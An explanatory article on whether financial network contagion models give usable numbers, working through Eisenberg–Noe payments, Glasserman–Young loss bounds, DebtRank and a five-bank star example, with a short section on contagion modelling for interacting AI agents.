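# Do network contagion models give usable numbers or only qualitative insight?

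## What does a network contagion model calculate, and when is its answer usable?

A network contagion model calculates how trouble at one member of a connected system spreads to the others. The members, called nodes, can be banks, components of a power grid or AI agents. A link joins two nodes when trouble at one can reach the other, for example because one has lent the other money. The user supplies the nodes, the links and an initial shock, and the model calculates which nodes fail and the resulting losses.

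Much of the financial work dates from after the crisis of 2007–08. According to the survey *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Glasserman and Young, 2016), the crisis exposed how little regulators knew about who owed what to whom, and how little theory there was on whether ties between banks steady the system or weaken it. Ties can do both, since they let a bank spread its risks but also let losses pass from one bank to another. The problem soon attracted statistical physicists, ecologists and engineers as well as economists, according to the review *Network models of financial systemic risk* (Caccioli, Barucca and Kobayashi, 2017).

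A network contagion model always produces a number, but whether anyone should act on it depends as much on the decision as on the model.

### One bank and its four creditors

A bank's assets are its claims on other banks and its outside assets, such as mortgages and business loans. Its debts are what it owes to other banks and to outsiders, such as depositors. Its equity is its assets minus its debts. Equity belongs to the shareholders and absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. A bank's exposure to another bank is the amount it could lose if that bank failed.

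*How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?* (Glasserman and Young, 2013) uses a star-shaped network of five banks. The bank in the middle, the hub, has outside assets of 150. It owes 140 in total, 100 to outsiders and 10 to each of the four smaller banks, so its buffer (assets minus debts) is 10. Each smaller bank has outside assets of 50 plus its claim of 10 on the hub, and owes 55 to outsiders. Its buffer is therefore 5, half its exposure to the hub.

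Suppose the hub's outside assets lose value. A loss of up to 10 hurts only the hub's shareholders. Beyond that the hub cannot pay everyone, and somebody has to work out who gets what. The standard method is the payment rule of Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*. A bank that can pay its debts in full does so. A bank that cannot pays out everything it has, its shareholders get nothing, and each creditor receives the same fraction of its claim. As a formula:

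$$p_i = \min\Big\{\bar p_i,\;\; c_i - x_i + \sum_j a_{ji}\,p_j\Big\}$$

Here $p_i$ is what bank $i$ pays and $\bar p_i$ is what it owes. $c_i$ is its outside assets, and $x_i$ is the loss they take from the shock. $a_{ji}$ is the share of bank $j$'s debts owed to bank $i$, so the sum is what $i$ collects from the other banks.

A shock of 80 leaves the hub with assets of 70 and debts of 140, so it pays half of every claim. Outsiders receive 50 of their 100, and each small bank receives 5 of its 10. Each small bank now has 55 in assets and 55 in debts, so it is still solvent but has no buffer left.

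A shock of 100 leaves the hub with 50 to cover debts of 140. Its creditors' recovery rate, the share of a claim that a creditor gets back after a default, drops to 50/140, or about 36%. Each small bank now collects about 3.6, which leaves it with assets of 53.6 against debts of 55, so all four fail along with the hub. The small banks' creditors still recover about 97%.

| Who bears the loss | Shock of 80 | Shock of 100 |
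|---|---|---|
| Shareholders of the hub | 10 | 10 |
| Outside creditors of the hub | 50 | 64.3 |
| Shareholders of the four small banks | 20 | 20 |
| Outside creditors of the four small banks | 0 | 5.7 |
| Total | 80 | 100 |

Both columns add up to the shock because, as Caccioli and colleagues point out, the payment rule only redistributes losses. The total grows only if the model includes other sources of loss, such as the legal costs and hurried sales that come with a real bankruptcy.

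A slightly larger shock can cause many more banks to fail while adding little to creditors' losses. At a shock of 80, one bank fails. At 81, all five fail, but the small banks' creditors lose less than 0.3 in total. Someone who looked only at the number of failures would see a contained accident at 80 and a catastrophe at 81.

The star network needs only one pass of arithmetic, because the small banks owe the hub nothing. Many networks contain loops, which can require repeated passes. The survey by Glasserman and Young gives an example with four banks, A to D. Households owe bank C 160 but pay it only 40. C is also due 100 from B, so it seems to have 140 to meet debts of 250, and it underpays A and D. D then fails and underpays A, A fails and underpays B, and B fails and can pay C only 91.5. C therefore has 131.5 rather than 140, and the calculation has to be repeated from that figure.

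Each pass lowers the payments a little until they settle, here with C paying 130 in total and B paying C 90. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one, so the model's answer does not depend on where the calculation starts.

### What counts as the loss

First-round loss is the loss that the shock causes directly. Second-round loss is the further loss caused by the links between nodes. The amplification ratio is the total loss from both rounds in the linked system, divided by the loss from the same shock with the links removed. To make the comparison fair, Glasserman and Young replace every claim between banks with a safe outside asset, and every debt between banks with an outside debt, so that each bank keeps its original buffer.

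Even on the star, the ratio depends heavily on what one chooses to add up. Take the shock of 100:

- Count every loss where it finally lands, on shareholders and outside creditors, and the total is 100 with the links and 100 without them. The ratio is 1.
- Count only the buffers that banks lose. The hub loses 10 in the first round and the small banks lose 20 in the second, against 10 with the links removed. The ratio is 3.
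- Count direct losses of equity plus every unpaid debt, including debts between banks, which is the measure behind Glasserman and Young's results on expected losses. The 5.7 then appears twice, once when the hub fails to pay the small banks and again when they fail to pay their own creditors. The total is 105.7 and the ratio is about 1.06.

Each of these is legitimate, since a deposit insurer has reason to care about unpaid depositors and a bank supervisor about lost buffers. But two studies can report very different amplification even when they calculate the same value for every payment in the network.

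The shock has been fixed so far, but a model also needs a probability for each size of shock to calculate how likely failures are. If every loss between 0 and 150 at the hub were equally likely, the hub would fail in 14 cases out of 15, and the small banks would also fail in 7 of those 15. The transmission probability is the chance that a failure at one node causes a failure at a node linked to it. Here it would be one half for each link from the hub, and the hub's failure would cause two further failures on average. The propagation rate is the average number of further failures caused by each failure in a network. Neither the transmission probability nor the propagation rate requires a balance sheet, so both can in principle describe networks without debts.

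The star omits several ways that losses spread, because it passes them on only when a bank fails to pay. In practice, a claim can lose current value because the debtor has become less likely to pay, which is called a mark-to-market loss. DebtRank, a rival family of models, passes on these losses before any default. A bank short of cash may also be forced to sell assets in a fire sale, which lowers their price and hurts everyone else who holds them. Lenders may also withdraw their funding. According to the survey, the days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in 2008 looked more like a run on funding than a cascade of defaults.

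Calibration, which means setting a model's parameters from data, is also difficult because the data are poor. Even regulators with access to confidential records lack detailed knowledge of many parts of the financial network, according to the same survey. A back-test is one way to find out how much this matters. It compares a model's past outputs with what happened, or with another measure of the same risk. A stress test instead calculates how institutions would fare in a specified severe scenario. The calculations with shocks of 80 and 100 are small stress tests, which show what would follow if the hub lost that much but not whether it will.

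### Five kinds of answer, and what each is good for

Under the payment rule, each small bank would need a buffer of about 6.4 instead of 5 to survive the shock of 100, because that is how much of the bank's claim of 10 the hub cannot pay. A regulator setting a capital requirement, the minimum equity that banks must hold, needs a point estimate like this because it has to choose a specific figure. *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (Financial News, 2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee chose in November 2026 to keep a 13% capital benchmark for major banks. A contagion model whose output could be wrong by several percentage points in either direction would not help anyone choose between 12% and 14%.

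When bankruptcy costs are uncertain, the model's answer is often better given as a range. If bankruptcy costs nothing, a shock must exceed 80 to sink all five banks. Glasserman and Young also consider a case where each unit of shortfall destroys another half unit of value, and a shock of 57 is then enough. Suppose the government must decide whether to rescue the hub to save the other banks, and knows only that bankruptcy costs lie between these two cases. Without a rescue, the small banks survive if the hub has lost 40 and fail if it has lost 90. Their fate is uncertain only if the hub has lost between roughly 57 and 80. The United States government faced a similar choice over the insurer AIG in 2008, with incomplete information about AIG's payment obligations.

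Sometimes an upper bound on losses is all that anyone can establish. The hub owes the small banks 40 in total, so its failure cannot cost them more than 40 in unpaid debts, however bad the shock. If their buffers together exceeded 40, the hub could not make all four fail through unpaid debts. An upper bound can support a decision not to act, such as not imposing a new limit on lending between banks, but only if it is low. A high upper bound is compatible with serious contagion and with none at all. Similar bounds exist for the losses of whole financial systems, and calculating them requires surprisingly little knowledge of the links.

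Ranking nodes requires less accurate numbers than estimating losses does. The hub is dangerous partly because of its financial connectivity, the share of its debts that it owes to other financial institutions, which is 40 out of 140, or 29%. The small banks owe nothing to other banks, so their connectivity is zero. The hub comes first in any sensible ranking by danger to the others, and it would still come first if every claim in the network were half or twice as large. A supervisor with staff for one extra inspection can therefore choose which bank to visit without knowing how much its failure would cost. However, errors that distort the figures for some banks more than others can change the ranking.

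That leaves the direction of an effect, meaning whether a change makes things better or worse. For example, larger buffers at the small banks reduce failures in the star, and higher bankruptcy costs reduce payments. Knowing the sign can be enough to decide whether to tighten or loosen a rule, particularly if the step is easy to reverse. But the sign can also differ between models. In Allen and Gale's 2000 model, a system in which every bank lends to every other withstands shocks better than a ring in which each bank borrows from one neighbour. Brusco and Castiglionesi's 2007 model adds the assumption that banks protected against cash shortages take bigger risks with their investments, and the ring then withstands shocks better.

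From here on, an answer is "actionable" if it is accurate enough to change a decision of this kind correctly. How accurate it must be depends on the decision. If a model can establish only that the small banks need a buffer between 5.5 and 9, that range is a good basis for raising the requirement above 5 but a poor one for choosing its exact level. Even an exact loss forecast is not actionable if the regulator would have done the same thing without it.

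### Why the question now extends to AI agents

AI agents are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and, often, by exchanging messages with other agents. They delegate work to each other and have recently begun to make payments to each other. In June 2026 Mastercard launched a service for transactions between agents, as PYMNTS reported in *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that the hundreds of millions of settlements on x402, a widely used payment protocol, don't measure adoption, because an interested party can manufacture them for almost nothing. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, cites recent incidents as evidence that both single agents and the dynamics among several are hard to control. In an October survey by the Bank and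 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of firms reported agents that act within defined restrictions and only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Contagion models for agents already exist, although what one agent stands to lose when another fails is much less clear than what a lender stands to lose on a debt of 10. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, model failures that spread along a graph of which agent depends on which. They describe their numbers as illustrative and calibration as the central problem, which they leave unsolved.

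## How much can direct spillovers add to the initial loss?

A direct spillover is a loss a bank suffers because another bank has failed to pay it in full. Calculating these losses exactly requires knowing how much each bank owes every other bank. In a 2013 working paper, Glasserman and Young found a way to calculate an upper limit on the losses without all this information, using the Eisenberg–Noe payment rule and a few figures about each bank. They used it to determine whether one bank's failure can bring down a given group of others, and how much the links between banks add, on average, to the losses of the whole system.

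### When one bank cannot topple others

The answer to the question about toppling rests on a figure that Glasserman and Young call the contagion index:

$$\text{contagion index of bank } i \;=\; w_i\,\beta_i\,(\lambda_i-1)\;=\;\beta_i\,(c_i-w_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is the bank's buffer, $\beta_i$ is its financial connectivity, $c_i$ is its outside assets, and $\lambda_i = c_i/w_i$ is the leverage of those assets. In the expression on the right, $c_i-w_i$ is the amount by which the bank's losses would exceed its buffer if its outside assets became worthless, and $\beta_i$ is the share of its unpaid debts that would fall on other financial institutions.

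Bank $i$ cannot make a whole group of banks fail if the group's buffers add up to more than bank $i$'s index. The hub of the five-bank star has a buffer of 10, leverage of 15 and connectivity of 2/7, so its index is 40. The four small banks have buffers of only 20 in total, so the hub can make them all fail. The smallest shock that can do so is the group's total buffer divided by the hub's connectivity, plus the hub's own buffer. This gives 20 ÷ (2/7) + 10 = 80, the tipping point in the star.

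The condition holds for any pattern of links. A bank fails only after its own buffer is used up, so making a group of banks fail takes losses at least equal to the sum of their buffers, and all of those losses must come from what bank $i$ fails to pay. The condition still holds if losses travel round a loop back to bank $i$, because this increases both its shortfall and the part of the shortfall that falls on outsiders.

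Glasserman and Young applied the index to data from the European Banking Authority's 2011 stress test. Among the 50 largest banks, the index averaged 3.2 times the bank's own buffer, so the condition does not rule out a typical bank toppling three others with buffers the size of its own. It does rule out some frightening cases, such as BNP Paribas bringing down both Deutsche Bank and HSBC through unpaid debts. By the paper's figures, BNP Paribas had an index of about €86 billion, and the other two banks had combined buffers of €117 billion. But the condition does not rule out Deutsche Bank bringing down both HSBC and Barclays, because its index was about €174 billion and their combined buffers were €133 billion.

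Contagion that is possible may still be very unlikely, so Glasserman and Young compare the probability that losses at bank $i$ alone cause the group to fail with the probability that bank $i$ and the whole group fail through independent losses on their own assets. They call contagion "weak" if the independent failures are at least as likely. For a broad family of loss distributions, contagion is weak whenever bank $i$'s index is no larger than a weighted average of the group's outside assets. This condition holds in the star, where the index is 40 and each small bank has outside assets of 50. It also holds in every network whose banks all have equal outside assets, because a bank's index cannot exceed its own outside assets.

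For Deutsche Bank, HSBC and Barclays, independent failures are 3.89 times as likely as contagion, even if a bank is as likely to lose 90% of its outside assets as 10%. Under more realistic distributions, the ratio rises to about its twentieth power, but both events are then so improbable that the comparison hardly matters. Contagion is not always weak when the victims are small, as Deutsche Bank failed Glasserman and Young's test for weak contagion when paired with the two smallest German banks in their sample.

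A more serious weakness is that the index compares one bank's failure with the full buffers of the others. In a crisis, the same bad mortgages may already have reduced every bank's buffer. If each small bank in the star first loses 3 on its own assets, its buffer falls from 5 to 2, and the shock at the hub needed to make all four fail drops from just over 80 to just over 38. Glasserman and Young acknowledge in their later survey that this kind of analysis leaves out simultaneous shocks, though their result on system-wide losses includes them.

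### The limit on expected losses

With $\bar L$ for the expected loss with the links and $\bar L^{o}$ for the expected loss without them, the working paper proves that

$$\frac{\bar L}{\bar L^{o}}\;\le\;1+\frac{\sum_i \delta_i c_i}{(1-\beta^{+})\sum_i c_i}$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the probability that bank $i$'s own losses exceed its buffer, and $c_i$ is again its outside assets. The ratio $\sum_i \delta_i c_i/\sum_i c_i$ is the average default probability, weighted by outside assets. $\beta^{+}$ is the financial connectivity of the most connected bank. The formula does not specify which banks are linked to each other.

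The proof has three steps.

1. Suppose a bank's losses exceed its buffer by one unit. Its creditors write down their claims by one unit, and at most $\beta^{+}$ of that falls on other financial institutions. If their buffers have also gone, they pay their own creditors that much less, and at most $(\beta^{+})^2$ falls on financial institutions again. The write-downs add up to at most $1+\beta^{+}+(\beta^{+})^2+\dots = 1/(1-\beta^{+})$.
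2. For the permitted loss distributions, a bank that has already lost its whole buffer can expect to lose no more from then on than it could have expected to lose at the start. Its expected loss beyond the buffer is therefore at most $\delta_i$ times its total expected loss.
3. If every bank expects to lose the same fraction of its outside assets, adding up the banks and dividing by the total expected shock gives the formula.

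The formula is slightly looser than necessary. It permits some extra loss even if no bank owes another anything, because the last step counts the part of the shock beyond the buffers one time too many. Correcting this multiplies the permitted extra loss by $\beta^{+}$.

In the European data, the highest connectivity was 0.43, at the Belgian bank Dexia and the German DZ Bank. The stress test did not report what each bank owed to other banks, so Glasserman and Young assumed that each bank owed other banks as much as they owed it. If no bank's default probability exceeds 1%, the links can add at most 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.43), or 1.75%, to expected losses. The tighter version of the bound is about 0.75%.

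Bankruptcy costs raise the limit. Suppose that each unit of shortfall destroys a further $\gamma$ units of value. The extra loss is then at most

$$\frac{(1+\gamma)\sum_i \delta_i c_i}{\big[1-(1+\gamma)\beta^{+}\big]\sum_i c_i}$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.5, which Glasserman and Young consider large, this comes to 4.2%. The formula printed in the working paper omits the factor $1+\gamma$ from the numerator, which would give only 2.8%, but the paper's derivation and its figure of 4.2% both include the factor.

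These numbers are small, but they are averages over good and bad years. With connectivity of 0.43, each unit of loss beyond a buffer can cause up to 1.75 units of write-downs, including the original unit. The limit is only 1.75% because the formula multiplies this by a default probability of 1%, a step that no longer applies once banks are failing. If the 1% is an annual probability and all the extra loss falls in one year out of a hundred, the extra loss in that year could be 1.75 times the total direct loss of an average year without exceeding the limit. The average is therefore of little use to a finance ministry that wants to know how bad that one year could be.

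### What the loss measure counts

The limit also depends on an unusual way of adding up losses. In the star with a shock of 100, the small banks cannot pay 5.7 of what they owe. The measure used in the proof counts this shortfall twice, so it gives a total loss of 105.7 instead of the net loss of 100.

The working paper defines the total loss in two ways. Where it introduces the term, it adds the whole shock to the sum of all unpaid debts, which gives 195.7 for the same example. A few pages later it adds only the part of the shock that the banks' own buffers absorb, which gives 105.7. The published survey settles on the first definition and also applies it to the system without links, where the total is 190. The New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, uses the first definition too. In its post *Assessing Contagion Risk in a Financial Network* (2019), a shock of 94 to the same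 star network produces a total loss of 182 with the links and 178 without them.

Despite the inconsistency, the theorem's limit holds under either definition. For any given shock, the two definitions differ by the same amount with and without links, so the extra loss in the example is 5.7 under both. Only the percentage changes, from 5.7% of 100 to 3.0% of 190.

More importantly, all the amplification in the theorem's 5.7 comes from counting some losses more than once, because without bankruptcy costs the payment rule only moves losses around. Glasserman and Young defend this practice in their survey. They argue that contracts between banks help them manage cash and spread risk, so a write-down on such a contract destroys something of value even if the same money has already been counted as lost. That is reasonable, but nobody has shown that the lost value equals the size of the write-down.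 In the working paper, they concede that the measure may attribute too much of the loss to the network.

At a shock of 100, the links triple the loss of buffers but raise the theorem's measure by only 5.7%. The theorem does not limit the loss of buffers, so a limit of 1.75% should not reassure a bank supervisor who is worried about that loss.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The limit holds even if banks' losses are not independent, which is a strength because banks often hold similar assets. But it assumes that the loss distribution has an increasing failure rate, which means roughly that the larger a loss already is, the more likely it is to stop growing. Normal, exponential and uniform distributions meet this condition, but heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme losses are relatively common, do not.

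A rough calculation shows the possible size of this effect. Suppose the chance of a loss greater than $x$ is $1/(1+x/s)^2$, where $s$ is a constant, so that doubling a large loss makes it about four times rarer. If the default probability is still 1% and outside assets are 25 times the buffer, close to the European average, the expected loss beyond the buffer is 9.6% of the total expected loss, whereas the proof relies on its being at most 1%. With connectivity of 0.43, the same argument then gives a limit of almost 17% instead of 1.75%. Glasserman and Young consider heavy tails and find that direct failures can still be more likely than contagion if large shocks tend to hit several banks together. But that result compares probabilities and does not establish the limit on expected loss under heavy tails.

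The assumption that every bank expects to lose the same fraction of its assets is also optimistic if fragile banks hold riskier assets. If two groups of banks have equal outside assets and default probabilities of 10% and 1%, the formula uses the simple average, 5.5%. But if the fragile group expects to lose five times as much as the other, the proof requires an average weighted by expected losses, which is 8.5%.

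Default probabilities and connectivity matter even more. *Empirical Network Contagion for U.S. Financial Institutions* (Duarte and Jones, 2017, revised 2019), a New York Fed staff report, shows that the average default probability of US bank holding companies (firms that own banks) peaked at around 6% in the financial crisis. The report gives an example with connectivity of 0.8. One small US firm, Investors Financial Services, had connectivity above 0.95 until a larger bank bought it in 2007. The table applies Glasserman and Young's formulas to these values.

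| Highest connectivity | Extra loss if default probability is 1% | Extra loss if it is 6% | Extra loss at 1%, with bankruptcy costs of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 1.75% | 10.5% | 4.2% |
| 0.80 | 5% | 30% | no limit |
| 0.95 | 20% | 120% | no limit |

"No limit" means that the proof cannot establish a limit, because each round of losses could be larger than the one before. Actual losses would still be limited, since no creditor can lose more than its claim.

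The theorem also leaves out fire sales, withdrawals of funding and mark-to-market losses. This is a large omission, since the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, estimated that mark-to-market losses made up roughly two-thirds of the losses that banks attributed to the weakness of their trading partners in the crisis. Glasserman and Young stress that their results concern simple domino effects and do not show that contagion in general is unimportant. Citing the 1.75% as evidence that financial networks are safe therefore goes well beyond the paper.

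### The limit for the United States

Duarte and Jones estimated the limit on extra losses for every quarter from 2002 to 2016. They took balance sheets from regulatory filings and default probabilities from the rating company Moody's, and used averages for types of firms that do not file detailed accounts. The network covers around 85% of the assets of the US financial system, according to Liberty Street Economics' *How Large Are Default Spillovers in the U.S. Financial System?* (2019). The limit was close to zero from 2002 to 2007, rose to as much as 40% in the first quarter of 2009, and had returned to its earlier level by 2015.

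The staff report gives a peak of 25% for the same quarter. It takes the most connected institution from the 20 largest bank holding companies, while in Duarte and Jones (2020), a set of slides with the same title, it is usually a group of large securities dealers. This difference is important because the limit is very sensitive to the highest connectivity, and raising that from 0.7 to 0.8 increases the limit by half. Strictly, the theorem requires the highest connectivity of *any* institution, including tiny ones. Duarte and Jones decided against this because a single small firm would then have driven the result. That seems sensible, but it means that their figure is an estimate of the limit and that losses are not guaranteed to stay below it.

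Measured connectivity depends partly on how debts are classified. Glasserman and Young mention an average of about 3% for US commercial banks, whereas Duarte and Jones put JPMorgan Chase at 54% at the end of 2016. Part of the gap is because Duarte and Jones treat all uninsured deposits as debts to other financial institutions, which they admit is unrealistic for most banks. When they counted only 20% of these deposits, the limit changed somewhat but followed the same pattern over time.

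That pattern suggests the limit is a poor early warning. It was close to zero shortly before the worst financial crisis in decades, mainly because the estimated default probabilities were tiny, even though Moody's had revised its method after seeing which firms failed. Duarte and Jones also calculated the limit with every firm's default probability fixed at 6%, and it stayed fairly high throughout the period. So the links could have spread large losses in 2006 as well, and the low limit would have reassured only someone who already believed bank failures were improbable.

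Even so, a low limit is informative if the inputs are sound. If the links can add at most 1% to expected losses, a regulator who cares about that measure can avoid the expense of mapping every debt. With a limit of 40%, the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 40%, so the limit cannot justify a new restriction on lending between banks.

Duarte and Jones tried to narrow the range by searching for the most and least harmful networks that would fit the balance sheets of late 2008. The most harmful network added 2.5% to expected losses, more than ten times the 0.2% added by the least harmful, although both fit the same balance sheets. Both figures are far below the limit of 11.4% that the staff report gives for the same period. The comparison is rough, because the published networks show only some of the institutions, but it suggests that when the limit is high, much of the range below it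 may be impossible for any network that fits the data. A regulator would have needed to know how much each institution owed each of the others to find where the system lay in the remaining range.

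## Why do rival models disagree about the same network?

Even a regulator who knew every debt between banks could get very different loss estimates from different models. The models make different assumptions about when a debtor's trouble starts to cost its creditors money and how much the creditors get back. *Rethinking Financial Contagion* (Visentin, Battiston and D'Errico, 2016) compared five such models.

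| Model | When a bank passes on losses | What its creditors recover |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenberg–Noe | When it cannot pay its debts in full | A proportional share of everything it has left |
| Rogers–Veraart | When it cannot pay its debts in full | The same, minus bankruptcy costs |
| Default cascades | Once, when its buffer is gone | A fixed share that the user chooses |
| One-pass DebtRank | Once, when it first loses any of its buffer | A fixed share that the user chooses |
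| Repeated DebtRank | Every time it loses more of its buffer | A fixed share that the user chooses |

The Rogers–Veraart model (2013) adds bankruptcy costs to the Eisenberg–Noe payment rule, so an insolvent bank loses a fixed fraction of its assets. Suppose the fraction is a tenth. If the hub of the five-bank star loses 10, it can still pay its debts of 140 in full. If it loses 11, it has 139 left. Its creditors would receive all 139 under Eisenberg–Noe, but they receive only about 125 under Rogers–Veraart.

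Default-cascade models assume that once a bank's buffer is gone, every creditor loses the same fixed share of its claim, so they don't calculate payments from what the failed bank still owns. Many studies set the recovery rate to zero. According to Caccioli and colleagues, researchers do this to examine the worst case, and because valuing a failed bank's assets and negotiating with its creditors takes a long time in a crisis.

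DebtRank passes on mark-to-market losses before any bank fails. If a bank loses 30% of its buffer, its creditors write down their claims on it by 30%, or by less if the recovery rate is above zero. In the original version of 2012, each bank passes on losses only once. Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015), in *DebtRank*, removed this restriction and derived the repeated form from banks' balance sheets:

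$$h_i(t+1)=\min\Big\{1,\;\;h_i(t)+(1-R)\sum_j \frac{A_{ij}}{w_i}\big[h_j(t)-h_j(t-1)\big]\Big\}$$

Here $h_i(t)$ is the share of bank $i$'s original buffer $w_i$ lost by round $t$, $A_{ij}$ is bank $i$'s claim on bank $j$, and $R$ is the recovery rate, which their own version sets to zero.

### A shock of 5 in two models

Suppose the hub of the star loses 5 on its outside assets. Its buffer falls from 10 to 5, and it has 145 to cover debts of 140. Under Eisenberg–Noe, the hub can still pay everyone, so the loss doesn't spread and the total loss of equity is 5.

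Under DebtRank with zero recovery, the hub has lost half its buffer, so each small bank writes down its claim of 10 on the hub by half. This wipes out the buffer of 5 at each of the four small banks, although the hub is still solvent, and the total loss of equity is 25. With a recovery rate of 60%, each small bank writes off only 2, all four survive, and the total loss is 13. Measured by lost equity, the amplification ratio for the same banks, debts and shock is 1, 5 or 2.6, depending on the model and the recovery rate.

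The table also shows the total equity loss for larger shocks. The two forms of DebtRank give identical results here because the star has no loops.

| Loss at the hub | Eisenberg–Noe | DebtRank, zero recovery | DebtRank, 60% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 13 |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 26 |
| 45 | 20 | 30 | 26 |
| 80 | 30 | 30 | 26 |

Nobody gains the 20 that the small banks lose in the first row. In DebtRank, creditors write down their claims while debtors keep their debts at face value, so the small banks value their claims on the hub at 20 in total while the hub still records a debt of 40. If the hub suffers no further losses, it will pay the 40 in full and the small banks will get their buffers back, provided that nobody has closed them or forced them to sell assets in the meantime.

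The two models therefore partly measure different things. Eisenberg–Noe calculates what each party ends up with after everyone has settled, which a deposit insurer needs to know. DebtRank roughly estimates what claims are worth before settlement, which matters more to a supervisor deciding this week whether a bank still meets its capital requirement.

### Why losses cannot grow under Eisenberg–Noe

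Visentin and colleagues show that under Eisenberg–Noe, the total loss of equity equals the initial shock minus whatever the banks fail to pay to outside creditors. In the star with a shock of 100, outside creditors lose 70, which leaves a loss of 30 for the shareholders. Lost equity therefore can never exceed the shock, however the banks are linked. Visentin and colleagues call this conservation of losses.

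They argue that studies using the Eisenberg–Noe model ruled out amplification from the start. Many studies had used this or similar models to find that contagion between banks is unlikely. The criticism is right about the total loss, but losses can still spread between banks when the total is conserved. After a shock of 80 to the star, two-thirds of the lost equity is at the small banks, which the shock did not hit directly.

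The paper also overgeneralizes when it treats the pattern of links as irrelevant to the banking system's final loss. The pattern is irrelevant if banks owe nothing to outsiders, but it can matter if they do. Suppose the hub owed all 40 to one small bank with a buffer of 5, instead of 10 to each of four such banks. With a shock of 80, that bank would lose 20. Its shareholders would bear 5 and its outside creditors 15. The total loss of equity would be 15 instead of 30.

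### Which models always give higher losses

Visentin and colleagues prove that, for any network and any shock, equity loss is never greater under Eisenberg–Noe than under Rogers–Veraart, and never greater under Rogers–Veraart than under repeated DebtRank.

The first part holds because bankruptcy costs can only reduce what a failed bank pays. For the second part, consider a creditor's claim on some bank. If the bank has lost its whole buffer under DebtRank, the creditor has already written the claim down to zero and can't lose more under any model. If the bank still has some buffer under DebtRank, it has at least as much under Rogers–Veraart, so there it pays in full and the creditor loses nothing. In both cases, DebtRank's write-down is at least as large as Rogers–Veraart's, and the same argument applies in each later round.

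The proof assumes a recovery rate of zero, although the paper's definition of DebtRank allows any rate. With 60% recovery, the ordering fails even on the star network, where Eisenberg–Noe gives the higher loss for any shock above 66.

One-pass DebtRank can give higher or lower losses than other models. A bank that passes on a small early loss cannot pass on a large later one, so the model can miss most of the damage. In one of the paper's examples, a chain of three banks, the last bank loses 65% of its equity under one-pass DebtRank and all of it under Eisenberg–Noe. The paper is inconsistent about how often one-pass DebtRank gives the lower estimate. Its main text describes such cases as unrealistic and reports that one-pass DebtRank gave higher losses than default cascades in every network in the empirical test. Its appendix reports that default cascades routinely gave much higher losses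 once the shock was large enough. One-pass DebtRank is therefore a poor choice for anyone who wants a cautious estimate.

The proven ordering makes the other models more useful together. If repeated DebtRank with zero recovery gives only small losses, or Eisenberg–Noe already gives large ones, the choice among the three does not matter. After a shock of 5 to the star, however, losses range from 5 to 25 and failures among the small banks from none to four, which does not help a government decide whether to support those banks. The true loss can also be above this range, because none of the three models includes fire sales or withdrawals of funding.

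### What happened with 50 European banks

Visentin and colleagues ran all five models on the 50 largest listed banks in the European Union, for every quarter from the end of 2005 to the autumn of 2015. Debts between individual banks are mostly confidential, so they generated 1,000 possible networks for each quarter from the banks' published totals and took the median result.

The first test cut the value of every bank's outside assets by 1%. Under Eisenberg–Noe, the second-round loss was too small to see on the study's chart, even during the financial crisis. Rogers–Veraart produced noticeable second-round losses only when the banks were already in serious trouble, as in early 2009 and in 2012–13, and the default cascade model produced slightly smaller ones. Both forms of DebtRank produced second-round losses throughout, which grew in the years before the crisis and generally shrank later.

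Visentin and colleagues then varied the size of the shock, using a single generated network for the second quarter of 2010. For shocks below 1.5%, hardly any banks failed, so the three models that spread losses only after a default produced almost no second-round losses, while DebtRank produced clear ones. Between 1.5% and 3%, the results of those three models depended heavily on whether certain well-connected banks failed. They conclude that a reasonably accurate loss estimate from such models requires exact knowledge of the links. Above 3%, all the models gave roughly similar results.

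This agreement offers limited reassurance because the test measures the share of equity that banks lose, which cannot exceed 100%. A bank whose outside assets are 25 times its equity buffer loses all its equity if those assets fall 4%. A shock of that size leaves very little equity for contagion to destroy, so any model would give about the same answer. The models therefore agree on large shocks, for which supervisors have the least use for them. The thresholds of 1.5% and 3% also come from one artificial network and would be different for banks with larger buffers.

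The test compares the models with each other, not with banks' actual losses, so it shows that the choice of model matters but not which model is right. DebtRank's estimated losses rose before the crisis, but part of this apparent warning may simply reflect that banks had too little equity, because DebtRank's write-downs do more damage when claims are large relative to buffers. A supervisor could see that shortage of equity in the banks' balance sheets without a network model.

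The amplification can be large. Bardoscia and colleagues applied repeated DebtRank to 183 listed European banks, using networks generated in a similar way, and simulated a 0.5% fall in the banks' outside assets. The final loss of equity was about three times the direct loss in normal years and six times in the crisis. For 2008, this shock pushed the banks' losses close to the maximum the model reached for any shock.

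### What the crisis losses show

The best evidence for DebtRank's basic idea comes from losses on weakened trading partners in the crisis. The Basel Committee (2011) attributed two-thirds of these losses to mark-to-market write-downs, which banks call credit valuation adjustments. Britain's Financial Services Authority put the share at four-fifths, according to Visentin and colleagues. A model in which creditors lose nothing until someone defaults leaves out most of these losses.

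Caccioli's review *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025) describes a related puzzle. Models in which losses spread only after a default typically produce little contagion when fitted to real banking systems, yet regulators are alarmed whenever a financial institution is in danger. Losses before default could explain this, but so could fire sales. The weakness of Eisenberg–Noe therefore does not by itself establish that DebtRank is right.

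The Basel figure also says less about DebtRank than its supporters suggest, for three reasons.

- Credit valuation adjustments apply mainly to derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Visentin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that banks do not revalue ordinary interbank loans in this way, but they use such loans as their benchmark. Their European test therefore applies a rule for one kind of contract to another.
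- The figure does not show how much of the loss spread from bank to bank. If falling house prices weakened two banks at once, each would write down its contracts with the other even if neither had passed anything on.
- Two-thirds is a share of losses and not a measure of how strongly a claim reacts when the debtor loses equity. It is compatible with a mild reaction to large losses of equity or a strong reaction to small ones.

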